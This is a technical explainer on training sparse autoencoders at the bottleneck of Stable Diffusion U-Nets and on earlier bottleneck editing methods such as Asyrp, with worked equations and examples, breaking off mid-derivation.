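# Sparse autoencoders on the bottleneck of diffusion-model U-Nets

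## Diffusion models, the U-Net bottleneck and sparse autoencoders

Diffusion models are neural networks that generate images by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Many of them, including the Stable Diffusion 1.x series of text-to-image models, use a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input through a down path, processes it at a narrow middle called the bottleneck, and expands it again through an up path. Anyone with a copy of the model can record the numbers at the bottleneck, but a single number usually has no clear meaning. Since 2024, several research groups have tried to interpret these numbers with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a technique from research on language models. An SAE is a small second network that rewrites a vector of such numbers as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call each dictionary entry a feature and hope that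 it stands for something a person can recognise, such as a dog or a cartoon style. Where this works, they can follow how an image takes shape inside the network and change it during generation by adding or removing features.

### From noise to image

Training starts from finished images. The training program picks an image $x_0$ and a denoising time $t$, and mixes the image with random noise $\varepsilon$ in proportions that depend on $t$. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, write the mixture as

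$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $\alpha_t$ sets how much of the image remains in the mixture. It is near 1 at $t = 0$, the finished image, and near 0 at $t = 1$, pure noise. Many papers count steps instead, often from 1 to 1,000, and dividing the step number by the total gives $t$. The network receives the mixture and the time, and predicts the noise that was added. Training reduces the squared difference between the predicted noise $\hat\varepsilon$ and the true noise over many images, times and draws of noise.

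A prediction of the noise is also a prediction of the image. Solving the mixture formula for $x_0$ gives

$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\hat\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}$$

so every step of generation yields a running estimate of the clean image. At first this estimate is poor. A network that minimises squared error does best by predicting the average of all the images that could lie under the noise, and near $t = 1$ almost any image could, so the estimate is a blur. It sharpens as $t$ falls.

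To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise and moves from each time $t$ to a slightly lower time $s$:

$$x_s = \sqrt{\alpha_s}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_s}\,\hat\varepsilon$$

The update takes the current estimate of the clean image and adds back a smaller amount of the predicted noise. Consider a single value with $x_t = 1.0$ and $\alpha_t = 0.25$, for which the network predicts noise of 0.9. The clean estimate is (1.0 − 0.866 × 0.9) / 0.5, or about 0.44. If $\alpha$ rises to 0.36 at the next step, the new value is 0.6 × 0.44 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.98. The value has hardly changed, although the clean estimate is far from 1.0. Because the steps are small, the network can revise its estimate many times before the image is final.

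This procedure is called DDIM sampling, after the paper's title. The general formula of Song and colleagues includes a term that adds fresh random noise at every step, and DDIM sets that term to zero. DDIM produced good images 10 to 50 times faster than the previous sampler, and 50 steps are now a common choice. For experiments on the network, the absence of fresh noise matters more than the speed, because the same starting noise and prompt always produce the same image. A researcher who changes an activation partway through sampling can therefore attribute any difference in the image to that change.

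### Text conditioning and guidance

Stable Diffusion runs this process on compressed images rather than pixels. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) first trained a separate autoencoder that compresses an image into a smaller array and expands it again, then applied diffusion to the smaller array. This autoencoder is unrelated to the sparse ones. According to *Unsupervised Semantic Correspondence Using Stable Diffusion* (2023), version 1.4 turns a 512 by 512 image with three colour channels into a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each position, which reduces 786,432 numbers to 16,384.

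The prompt enters the U-Net through cross-attention. A text encoder turns the prompt into 77 tokens, which are words, pieces of words or padding, and represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. Inside the U-Net, every position on the image grid produces a query vector, and every token produces a key vector and a value vector. The layer takes the dot product of each query with each key, converts the results into weights that sum to 1, and gives each position the mix of value vectors that its weights prescribe:

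$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $d$ is the length of a query. In this way, a position where a dog is forming can draw mainly on the token "dog".

Most text-to-image systems then strengthen the influence of the prompt with classifier-free guidance. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network both with and without the condition, by randomly replacing the condition with an empty one. During sampling they ran it both ways at every step and combined the two predictions:

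$$\tilde\varepsilon = (1+w)\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, c) - w\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, \varnothing)$$

The symbol $c$ stands for the prompt and $\varnothing$ for the empty prompt. The formula starts from the prediction with the prompt and adds $w$ times the difference that the prompt makes. If one value is 0.5 with the prompt and 0.3 without it, then $w = 6.5$ gives 0.5 + 6.5 × 0.2 = 1.8. A larger $w$ improves individual images but reduces the variety between them. *Generative Models* (2026) instead uses a strength $\lambda = 1 + w$, where $\lambda = 1$ means no extra guidance. Because conventions differ, a reported strength of 7.5 is ambiguous without its formula.

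Guidance complicates experiments on activations because every step contains two passes through the network. Suppose an edit shifts the predicted noise by a small amount $\delta$ in whichever pass receives it. If both passes receive it, the guided prediction moves by $(1+w)\delta - w\delta = \delta$. If only the pass with the prompt receives it, the prediction moves by $(1+w)\delta$, which is 7.5 times as much at $w = 6.5$. In *One-Step is Enough*, Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024) found that making the same SAE edit in both passes had little visible effect, and that adding it in the pass with the prompt and subtracting it in the other worked best.

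### The U-Net and its skip connections

*Faster Diffusion* (2023) lists the shape of the data at every layer of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 U-Net. According to *BK-SDM* (2023), all version 1 and version 2 models share the same block layout. The first layer widens the compressed image from four numbers per position to 320. The down path then halves the grid's width and height three times while the vectors at each position grow longer, and the up path reverses these stages.

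| Grid | Numbers per position | Numbers in one layer's output | Numbers in the skip connections at this size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 by 64 | 320 | 1,310,720 | 3,932,160 |
| 32 by 32 | 640 | 655,360 | 1,638,400 |
| 16 by 16 | 1,280 | 327,680 | 819,200 |
| 8 by 8 | 1,280 | 81,920 | 245,760 |

Most stages alternate between residual blocks and attention blocks. Residual blocks apply convolutions, which mix information from neighbouring positions, and take the denoising time as an input. Attention blocks mix information from distant positions and bring in the prompt. The bottleneck sits between the two paths, at the 8 by 8 size, and consists of a residual block, an attention block and a second residual block.

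Each of the 64 positions in the bottleneck corresponds to a patch of 64 by 64 pixels in the final image, though earlier layers have mixed in information from outside that patch. The name "bottleneck" is slightly misleading because the layer is narrow only in spatial resolution. It contains 81,920 numbers, five times as many as the compressed image.

Information can also bypass the bottleneck through skip connections. Each residual block on the up path takes the previous layer's output concatenated with a stored activation from the down path. The first block after the bottleneck, for instance, takes 1,280 numbers per position from the bottleneck and another 1,280 from the down path. Based on the layer shapes, the twelve skip connections together carry 6,635,520 numbers in each pass, 81 times as many as the bottleneck passes on.

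A count of numbers does not measure importance, but experiments support the same conclusion. *FreeU* (2023) describes a test that scales the main path and the skip connections separately before the up path combines them. Strengthening the main path suppressed fine, high-frequency detail in the images, whereas the skip connections carried mostly such detail and supplied much of what the up path uses.

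Schaerf, Alfarano and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Style and Content Transfer by Leveraging U-Net Skip Connections*, tested Stable Diffusion more directly. They stored activations while the model generated one image, then inserted them one group at a time while it generated a second image from a different prompt. Inserting the skip connections at the 16 by 16 size carried over the layout of the first image. In one example, the silhouette of an elephant and its savannah from the first image appeared with the stripes and colours of the second, a zebra picture. Inserting the bottleneck activation had an "almost imperceptible effect". Earlier work had found clear effects from the same kind of swap, but mostly in models that take no text prompt and generate one type of image, such as faces. The comparison shows that the skip connections can outweigh the bottleneck, but it relies on example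 pictures rather than a score, so it cannot show that the bottleneck has no influence.

Unedited information that arrives by other routes in the same pass can therefore weaken the effect of an edit at the bottleneck. The skip connections carry the edit's effect only from the next step, when the down path receives a slightly different image. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, suspect that this leakage, together with the guidance pass on the empty prompt, explains why their early edits needed a very large strength. A weak effect may also mean either that the feature is the wrong one or that the rest of the network is masking its effect.

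### The whole activation and the residual update

Studies of the U-Net bottleneck do not all record the same activations. In *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*, Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) named the bottleneck activations h-space and treated them as a place to edit images. *Decoding Diffusion* (2024) defines h-space as the output of the U-Net's middle layer, which is the whole activation that the up path receives from below.

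Several SAE studies use the residual update of the attention block instead. A block of this kind adds something to its input, and the update is what it adds. At the grid position in row $i$ and column $j$,

$$\Delta_{ij} = a^{\text{out}}_{ij} - a^{\text{in}}_{ij}$$

where $a^{\text{in}}$ and $a^{\text{out}}$ are the activations before and after the block. Surkov and colleagues chose updates because they wanted to find out what each block is responsible for. Tinaz and colleagues followed them, as did Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026), in *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*.

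In Stable Diffusion 1.x, h-space and the update are easy to confuse because both have the shape 8 by 8 by 1,280. H-space includes the input from the down path and the contributions of all three bottleneck layers, while the update includes only what one of those layers, the attention block, adds. If the down path has already encoded an object and the attention block doesn't change that part, the object can be present in h-space but absent from the update. The update also reflects more than the prompt, since the attention block contains self-attention, through which image positions exchange information, and a small feed-forward network. For these reasons, a reconstruction score on one quantity is weak evidence about the other.

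### Superposition

The SAE dictionary has more features than its input vectors have dimensions. A typical one has 5,120 features for 1,280-dimensional vectors. This design is based on the superposition hypothesis, the idea that networks store more features than they have dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and allowing some overlap between directions.

In a space of 1,280 dimensions, at most 1,280 directions can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but many more can be nearly perpendicular. Surkov and colleagues cite a bound showing that $d$ dimensions can hold at least $\exp(d\epsilon^2/8)$ unit vectors whose pairwise dot products are no larger than $\epsilon$. For $d = 1{,}280$ and $\epsilon = 0.25$, that is about 22,000 vectors.

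Overlapping features interfere with one another, as an example with five features and two dimensions shows. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), a small network trained on this example did not represent some of the features when they were often active. Once each feature was inactive 90 percent of the time, the network represented all five in a pentagon, with adjacent features 72 degrees apart. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) restates the toy model in two equations. The features $f$ produce an activation $x = Wf$, and the network recovers them as $\text{ReLU}(W^{T}x + b)$, where ReLU sets negative values to zero.

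With directions of length 1 and an offset $b$ of −0.31, a single feature active with strength 1 has a readout of 0.69 and the other four read zero, which is the right pattern. If two features that are not neighbours on the pentagon are both active with strength 1, their directions partly cancel, so both readouts fall to zero, while the absent feature between them shows 0.31. The arrangement is useful only if such pairs rarely occur together, which is why sparsity matters so much to the theory. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), frequent or important features tend to get cleaner directions, and the network packs the rare ones more tightly.

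Superposition would explain why a single number in the bottleneck has no clear meaning, since it would contribute to thousands of directions at once. It would also be a reason to search for a large set of directions from which each activation can be rebuilt using only a few. However, an SAE returns a sparse dictionary for whatever data it receives, so a good reconstruction does not by itself confirm that the bottleneck of an image model stores information in superposition.

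### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has an encoder, which computes the feature activations $z$ from an activation vector $x$, and a decoder, which rebuilds an approximation $\hat{x}$ from them. In the version that Tinaz and colleagues use,

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(\text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b))\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and $b$ is a learned offset. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the decoder direction of one feature, so the reconstruction is the offset plus the directions of the active features, each multiplied by that feature's activation. Training adjusts both matrices and the offset to lower the reconstruction loss $\|x - \hat{x}\|^2$.

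Without a limit on the number of active features the task would be trivial, because a dictionary with more entries than dimensions can copy any input exactly and has no need of meaningful directions. The obvious limit is a penalty on the count of non-zero activations. That count changes in jumps, however, and training by gradients cannot lower it directly. Earlier SAEs therefore penalised the sum of the activations, known as the L1 penalty:

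$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

This penalty pushes most activations to zero, but it also shrinks the useful ones, and the experimenter has to find by trial how many features a given $\lambda$ leaves active. TopK needs no penalty and fixes the number of active features in advance, but it gives a patch of empty sky the same number as a patch with a face in it. The BatchTopK rule used by Yeung and colleagues keeps the largest activations across a batch of vectors, so the number per vector is fixed only on average.

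Training can also leave part of the dictionary unused. A feature outside the top $k$ has an activation of zero and doesn't affect the reconstruction, so it gets no gradient from the loss. A feature that is never in the top $k$ therefore doesn't improve. Surkov and colleagues count a feature as dead when its activation has been zero for the last 10 million training examples.

The usual remedy is an auxiliary loss. In the form that Tinaz and colleagues give, it takes the error of the normal reconstruction, $e = x - \hat{x}$, and has the 256 features that have been inactive longest produce an approximation $\hat{e}$ of that error. The full loss is

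$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \alpha\,\|e - \hat{e}\|^2, \qquad \alpha = \tfrac{1}{32}$$

The second term trains dead features to reconstruct what the active ones miss, and some of them become useful enough to enter the top $k$. Surkov and colleagues write this term so that the dead features approximate the whole activation instead, and they found no dead features at the end of training.

The SAE encodes each spatial position separately. It uses the same encoder and decoder for all 64 positions of the bottleneck, and the encoder receives no information about a vector's location or neighbours except what the U-Net has already mixed into the vector. Arranging one feature's 64 activations on the grid gives a coarse map of where that feature is present, which researchers can lay over the finished image.

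A single bottleneck activation shows how much the method compresses. It holds 8 × 8 × 1,280 = 81,920 numbers. An SAE with 5,120 features computes 5,120 candidate activations at each position, or 327,680 in total. With $k = 10$ it keeps at most ten per position, and fewer if ReLU leaves fewer than ten above zero. The whole activation becomes at most 640 non-zero feature activations, one in 512 of the candidates. Suppose that the two largest at some position are 4.1 for a feature that responds to dogs and 2.3 for one that responds to grass. The reconstruction there is

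$$\hat{x} = b + 4.1\,f_{\text{dog}} + 2.3\,f_{\text{grass}} + \text{up to eight smaller terms}$$

To weaken the dog, a researcher subtracts a multiple of $f_{\text{dog}}$ at this position. To place a dog elsewhere, the researcher adds a multiple of $f_{\text{dog}}$ there. Such a change during generation is called an intervention.

Researchers normally apply interventions to the original activation rather than the reconstruction, which is lossy. With these settings, Tinaz and colleagues captured 50 to 57 percent of the variation in the bottleneck updates from the pass with the prompt. Adding a direction to the original activation keeps the rest of the variation, whereas substituting the reconstruction would remove it along with whatever the researcher meant to change.

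### The basic measures

That percentage is the explained variance, which is one minus the ratio of the squared reconstruction error to the total squared deviation of the activations from their mean. Intersection over union (IoU) compares two masks, such as a feature's map and the outline of a dog, by dividing the area they share by the total area they cover. Two masks of 20 cells each with 10 in common score 10/30, or 0.33. CLIP similarity measures how closely an image matches a text or another image by comparing their vectors from CLIP, a model trained to give images and their captions similar vectors. LPIPS is a learned measure of how different two images look, with higher values for larger differences. Editing studies often report CLIP similarity and LPIPS together to check that an edit brings an image closer to the intended concept without replacing everything else in it.

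## From edit directions to the first sparse autoencoder on the bottleneck

Researchers edited images at the bottleneck for about two years before anyone trained an SAE there. They wanted the kind of control that generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older family of image generators, already offered. A GAN turns one vector into one image, and moving that vector in a fixed direction can make any generated face smile. The closest counterpart to that vector in a diffusion model is the starting noise, but changing the noise tends to distort the image. Kwon and colleagues instead chose the U-Net's bottleneck because no skip connection feeds into it, its grid is the smallest, and the up path starts right after it.

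They also trained the same kind of edit at other layers. The first six layers produced hardly any visible change. The layers just before and just after the chosen one could produce the edit, but good settings were hard to find. Layers further along the up path produced severe artefacts. The comparison consists of example pictures, so it supports choosing the bottleneck but doesn't measure how much better the bottleneck is.

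### How Asyrp edits an image

Kwon and colleagues call their method the asymmetric reverse process, or Asyrp. To edit a photograph, they first run DDIM sampling backwards to find starting noise that reproduces it. They then generate the image again and add a shift $\Delta h_t$ to the bottleneck activation during the early steps. Let $\hat\varepsilon$ be the U-Net's normal noise prediction and $\hat\varepsilon^{\text{edit}}$ its prediction with the shift. The update is

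$$x_s = \sqrt{\alpha_s}\,\frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\hat\varepsilon^{\text{edit}}}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + \sqrt{1-\alpha_s}\,\hat\varepsilon$$

Each edited step needs two passes through the network because the estimate of the clean image uses the shifted prediction, while the term that adds noise back uses the normal one.

The reason for this asymmetry is that the two terms pull in opposite directions. If the shift raises the predicted noise by $\delta$, the first term removes more noise and the second term puts almost the same amount back. With the shifted prediction in both terms, the result changes by

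$$\Delta x_s = \left(\sqrt{1-\alpha_s} - \frac{\sqrt{\alpha_s}\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}\right)\delta$$

For a small step from $\alpha_t = 0.25$ to $\alpha_s = 0.2525$, applying the shift $\delta$ to both terms produces a change of (0.8646 − 0.8703)$\delta$, or about −0.006$\delta$. Applying it to the first term alone produces a change of −0.87$\delta$, about 150 times as large. Kwon and colleagues prove that the symmetric change is negligible when steps are small. They also show an image that looked almost identical after they added random noise to both terms.

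The proof covers a single step, however, and small changes in the same direction can add up. Dividing the ordinary DDIM update by $\sqrt{\alpha_s}$ gives

$$\frac{x_s}{\sqrt{\alpha_s}} = \frac{x_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}} + (r_s - r_t)\,\hat\varepsilon, \qquad r = \sqrt{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}$$

If every prediction between two times shifts by the same $\delta$, and we ignore the network's response to the altered image, the changes sum to $(r_s - r_t)\delta$ however many steps the sampler takes. Between $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\alpha = 0.36$, $r$ falls from 1.732 to 1.333, which changes the noisy image by 0.6 × (−0.399)$\delta$, or −0.24$\delta$. A consistent shift in both terms should therefore still have an effect, though a weaker one.

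In *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, Haas, Huberman-Spiegelglas and colleagues (2023) added their shifts to both terms and could still edit faces. Asyrp made the edits stronger, but scaling up the shifts without it gave very similar results with only one pass per step. A strong enough intervention at the bottleneck can therefore work without the asymmetry.

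In Asyrp, each step adds a shift of nearly full size, so the total shift grows with the number of steps. Kwon and colleagues trained with 40 steps and generated with 1,000, so they multiplied each shift by 40/1,000 to keep the total the same.

### Learning a shift for each attribute

The shift comes from a small network with two convolutional layers, which takes the bottleneck activation and the time as input. Each attribute needs its own network. Training uses a pair of texts such as "face" and "smiling face" and compares the edited estimate of the clean image with the unedited one:

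$$L = \lambda_{\text{CLIP}}\big(1 - \cos(\Delta I, \Delta T)\big) + \lambda_{\text{recon}}\,|\hat{x}_0^{\text{edit}} - \hat{x}_0|$$

$\Delta T$ is the difference between the CLIP vectors of the two texts, and $\Delta I$ is the difference between those of the two images. The first term rewards a change in the direction that the texts describe, and the second penalises changes to the picture as a whole. Training used 1,000 images, took about 20 minutes on three RTX 3090 graphics cards, and left the U-Net unchanged.

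The edit covers only part of denoising. For a smile, it runs from $t = 1$ to about $t = 0.51$. For a self-portrait in the style of Frida Kahlo, which requires a larger change, it continues to about $t = 0.32$.

A smile shift averaged over 20 faces had almost the same effect on other faces as shifts computed for each one, and averaging it over timesteps as well made little further difference. Scaling the shift changed the strength of the smile, and a negative multiple reversed the edit, although training had used only positive ones. Adding the shifts for two attributes produced both. An SAE relies on similar behaviour because its decoder gives each feature one direction to use in every image.

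The shifts were not fully consistent. For styles absent from the training images, averaged shifts gave slightly different results from individual ones. The shift at each timestep also moved further from the average across timesteps as denoising progressed. Some later SAE work on Stable Diffusion varies its edits by timestep.

Kwon and colleagues asked 80 people to compare Asyrp with DiffusionCLIP, a method that retrains the whole diffusion model for each edit. Participants preferred Asyrp overall in 95 percent of comparisons for smiling and sad faces, 63 percent for face styles absent from the training data, and 77 percent for churches. The 95 percent figure is the least reliable, because no official DiffusionCLIP models existed for those two expressions and the researchers trained their own. Asyrp is still a standard baseline, and CASL, a later SAE method, compares against it.

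Asyrp seldom changed the overall style of an image or the objects around the main one. It also had difficulty with a model trained on the varied photographs of ImageNet. A single orange, a group of oranges, a cut orange and a segment had different bottleneck representations, so the researchers had to collect similar images before they could learn a shift. One word may therefore correspond to several directions. An SAE's dictionary has room for all of them, but a search for "the orange feature" may find only one.

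*Training-Free Content Injection Using H-Space in Diffusion Models* (Jeong, Kwon and Uh, 2024) combines bottleneck features from two images to insert the content of one into the other. *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026) applies the Asyrp approach to artistic style in latent diffusion models and reports that activations for different artists form separate clusters at four noise levels. *GeoNaviDiff* (2026) also builds on the Asyrp update.

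### Directions found without text

Asyrp can find only attributes that someone has already put into words. Haas and colleagues instead looked for directions in the activations themselves, mainly in a face-generating model that takes no prompt. At each step, the model's bottleneck holds an 8 by 8 grid of 512-number vectors, or 32,768 numbers in total.

The simplest method Haas and colleagues used was principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most, then the perpendicular direction that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. They generated random faces, ran PCA on the activations separately at each denoising step, and combined the components of the same rank across steps into one edit. Several of the leading components changed pose, gender, age or smile. Random shifts of the same length caused only minor changes, and larger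 ones quickly degraded the image.

PCA mostly found changes to the whole face. For local changes, the researchers used the Jacobian

$$J_t = \frac{\partial \hat\varepsilon}{\partial h_t}$$

This matrix describes how a small change in each bottleneck number affects each number in the predicted noise. Its leading right singular vectors are the bottleneck directions that most affect the prediction for one image. For a 256 by 256 colour image the matrix has about 6.4 billion entries, so the method never stores it. Instead, the method starts from random vectors and repeatedly multiplies them by $J_t^{T}J_t$, which turns them towards the leading directions. The resulting edits opened and closed eyes or raised eyebrows, and directions found on one face had similar effects on others.

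Haas and colleagues also used labels. A classifier picked out generated faces with and without an attribute, and the average difference between their activations became the edit direction. These directions were often entangled, meaning that an edit for one attribute also changed others. To separate two directions, the researchers removed from one its component along the other:

$$v_{1\perp 2} = v_1 - \frac{\langle v_1, v_2\rangle}{\|v_2\|^2}\,v_2$$

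They tested five attributes by removing the other four directions from each one and measuring the change in CLIP's score for every attribute.

| Edit | Intended change, original direction | Largest side effect | Intended change after projection | Largest side effect after projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 0.26 | 0.31 (gender) | 0.24 | 0.20 (glasses) |
| Glasses | 0.32 | 0.68 (age) | 0.38 | 0.36 (hat) |
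| Age | 0.74 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.59 | 0.38 (glasses) |
| Gender | 0.66 | 0.58 (age) | 0.39 | 0.20 (smile) |
| Hat | 0.41 | 0.66 (gender) | 0.44 | 0.13 (smile) |

Projection helped in every row but did not remove the side effects. The glasses edit affected the hat score more after projection (0.36) than before (0.14). Directions can be perpendicular at the bottleneck and still have related effects on the image, because the layers that follow are nonlinear. CLIP's scores may also fail to separate the attributes. Either way, a small overlap between two SAE decoder directions does not guarantee that their edits are independent.

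The methods that used no labels gave less interpretable results on models trained on churches and bedrooms, possibly because each direction covers the whole 8 by 8 grid. The mouth is in roughly the same place in every aligned portrait, so one grid-wide direction can produce a smile, but the positions of windows and beds vary between images. An SAE that encodes each position separately can use the same feature wherever the object appears. Unlike PCA, it can also learn features that are not perpendicular to each other, and more of them than there are dimensions.

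### How directions differ between images

The Jacobian of Haas and colleagues connects the bottleneck to the U-Net's output. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Latent Space of Diffusion Models*, studied the connection from the input to the bottleneck, $J_x = \partial h/\partial x$. They used it to define distances between noisy images, where ordinary pixel distances mean little. In their definition, called a pullback metric, the size of a small change $v$ to the noisy image is the size of the change that it causes at the bottleneck:

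$$\|v\|_{\text{pb}}^2 = v^{T}J_x^{T}J_x\,v$$

If one change of length 1 moves the bottleneck activation by 3 and another moves it by 0.5, the first counts as six times as large. The leading singular vectors of $J_x$ are the changes that move the bottleneck activation most. Park and colleagues edited images by changing the noisy image along one of these vectors at a single time $t$. Edits at $t = 1$ could change age or species, while edits at $t = 0.6$ changed details such as nose colour or facial expression.

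They then compared the leading directions across 15 sample images. The directions were most alike at $t = 1$ and diverged as denoising went on. An edit direction transferred well from one image to another at $t = 1$ but poorly at $t = 0.6$. The directions also varied more over time in an ImageNet model than in a face model. In Stable Diffusion, similar prompts produced similar sets of directions, and the prompt's influence weakened after about $t = 0.7$.

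These results can be reconciled with the finding that one smile shift works on every face, because the two studies tested different things. Kwon and colleagues tested shared shifts for named attributes, such as a smile or a Gothic church, in the earlier part of denoising and on models trained on one kind of image. Park and colleagues compared whole sets of directions, and the direction for a smile can stay the same while others change. A fixed SAE dictionary can also accommodate differences between images, since different features can activate for each one. It is less clear whether one feature has the same effect in different images and at different times in denoising, and the results from Park and colleagues are a reason for caution. Their own edits also sometimes had unwanted effects, such as a beard edit that turned a woman into a man and directions in Stable Diffusion that caused abrupt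 changes.

### Sparsity in an image denoiser

An SAE assumes that a few features are enough to describe each bottleneck activation, whereas an edit direction can work even if the activations are not sparse. *Elucidating the representation of images within an unconditional diffusion model denoiser* (Kadkhodaie, Mallat and Simoncelli, 2025) measured sparsity throughout a U-Net without training an SAE. The network had about 13 million parameters and learned to remove noise from 1.2 million ImageNet pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. It had no attention layers and received no prompt, class label or noise level. Its middle block had 512 channels, meaning that it computed 512 numbers at each grid position.

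The researchers averaged each channel over the grid, which left 512 numbers per image at the middle block. A ReLU makes all activations zero or positive, so an average of zero means that the channel's pattern appears nowhere in the image. For $d$ channels with averages $a_i$, they measured sparsity with the participation ratio

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i a_i\right)^2}{d\sum_i a_i^2}$$

With four channels, the averages (1, 1, 1, 1) give 16/16 = 1, (1, 1, 0, 0) give 4/8 = 0.5, and (1, 0, 0, 0) give 1/4 = 0.25. Lower values mean that the activity is concentrated in fewer channels.

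The ratio rose from input to output in the down-path blocks and fell in the middle and up-path blocks. At the output of the middle block it was roughly 0.2 to 0.3, equivalent to about 100 to 150 equally active channels out of 512. Kadkhodaie and colleagues explain this pattern by analogy with denoising methods that predate neural networks. Those methods convert a noisy image into a form in which a few large values describe the picture and the noise is spread thinly over all values, then suppress the small values and convert the rest back. In the U-Net, the down path would prepare this form, and the middle block would start suppressing the noise. This explanation is inferred from where sparsity increases, and switching off individual channels and measuring the remaining noise would test it more directly.

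The middle block was also the most stable part of the network. As the noise level varied, its vector of averages changed much more in length than in direction, except near zero noise, where it collapsed. To see what information the vector held, the researchers generated new images with the same 512 averages as a chosen photograph. The new images had similar layouts and textures but differed in detail.

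Some channels responded to only a small fraction of images, such as those with dog faces, birds on branches or regular grids. Others responded to most images and were harder to interpret. When the researchers clustered images by their channel averages, the clusters reflected a scene's general look more than the type of object. Dogs, for example, clustered by pose rather than breed.

These results are encouraging for SAEs because the activity is concentrated in a minority of channels, which suits a method that keeps only a few features, and its direction is stable enough that one dictionary might work at many noise levels. But if some single channels already have a recognisable meaning, an SAE has to improve on them to be worth training. Patterns present in nearly every image also fit a sparse code poorly, because they must either enter the learned offset or take up some of the $k$ active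 features at most positions. And if the bottleneck represents poses and layouts, a test based only on object names will miss many good features.

It is unclear how far this carries over to Stable Diffusion, whose bottleneck has attention layers that bring in a prompt and activations that can be negative. The measurements are also averages over the whole grid, while an SAE encodes single positions. A channel active at only one position still contributes to the average, so individual positions may well have fewer active channels than the average does.

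### H-Space Sparse Autoencoders

In *H-Space Sparse Autoencoders*, a paper for a NeurIPS workshop on safe generative AI, Ijishakin, Ang and colleagues (2024) brought SAEs to the search for edit directions. They present a computationally efficient way to automatically detect interpretable directions in the latent space of diffusion models. Their main claim is that changing a single SAE feature at a single denoising step meaningfully changes the image. They describe this as a step towards controlling the output of image generators and making it safer.

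The abstract by Ijishakin and colleagues does not give the diffusion model, training images, dictionary size, sparsity level or any scores. It also does not explain how the researchers decided that a feature was interpretable or a change meaningful. It is unclear whether their work came first. In the same year, Surkov and colleagues described theirs as the first investigation of SAEs for interpretability in text-to-image diffusion models, while the abstract by Ijishakin and colleagues refers only to diffusion models in general.

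In Asyrp, a researcher names an attribute and then trains a network to find the corresponding shift. With an SAE, the researcher trains once, without choosing an attribute, and must then interpret the dictionary of candidate directions that the SAE learns. This way, the researcher does not have to guess in advance what the model represents, but has far more labelling and checking to do afterwards.

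Editing a single step could plausibly have an effect. Asyrp shifts the activation over roughly half of denoising to produce a smile, but Park and colleagues changed age and species by altering the noisy image only once. From the next step onwards, the skip connections also carry an edit's effect, so the effect of an early edit has more steps to grow. How significant the claim is therefore depends on which step the researchers edited and how strongly, and the abstract specifies neither.

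Whether an image change is good evidence for a feature also depends on what other directions would have done. Kwon and colleagues tried random shifts at the bottleneck. Shifts as long as the smile shift caused small changes and shifts three times as long caused varied visual changes, but the images still looked realistic in both cases. In the face model of Haas and colleagues, large random shifts degraded the image. In some models, then, almost any large enough shift at the bottleneck may produce a recognisable change. Good evidence for a feature would show that it causes the same change in many different images and that random directions of equal length do not.

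### Two ways to intervene

A researcher can change a feature in two ways. Let $x$ be the activation at one grid position, $z$ its feature activations, $\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b$ the reconstruction, and $e = x - \hat{x}$ the part the SAE failed to reconstruct. Suppose the researcher wants to raise feature $i$, with decoder direction $f_i$, by $c$.

One way is to edit the code and decode it, then put the result in place of the original activation:

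$$x_{\text{decode}} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + c f_i + b = \hat{x} + c f_i$$

The other is to leave the original activation in place and add the direction to it:

$$x_{\text{add}} = x + c f_i = \hat{x} + e + c f_i$$

The results differ by exactly $e$. For example, suppose the activation is $x = (3.0, 2.0, 1.0)$ and the SAE has two features and no offset. The dog feature has direction (1, 0, 0) and activation 2.8, and the grass feature has direction (0, 1, 0) and activation 1.5. The reconstruction is (2.8, 1.5, 0), so the error is $e = (0.2, 0.5, 1.0)$. A researcher wants to raise the dog feature's activation by 2.

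| Activation passed on | First number | Second number | Third number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Decoded, no edit | 2.8 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Decoded, dog feature raised by 2 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Original plus 2 times the dog direction | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

Decoding without any edit moves the activation by $\sqrt{0.04 + 0.25 + 1}$, or 1.14, more than half the length of the intended change. The same kind of loss occurs wherever the reconstruction replaces the original, even at positions the researcher doesn't edit. In a real SAE it can be large. If the explained variance is 50 percent, the root-mean-square error is $\sqrt{0.5}$, or 71 percent, of the activations' root-mean-square distance from their mean. A fair test therefore compares the image generated from the edited reconstruction with one generated from the unedited reconstruction. Comparing it with the original image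 would mix the effect of the feature with that of the missing information.

It is also possible to decode an edited code $z'$ and add the error back. This gives

$$W_{\text{dec}}\,z' + b + e = x + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$$

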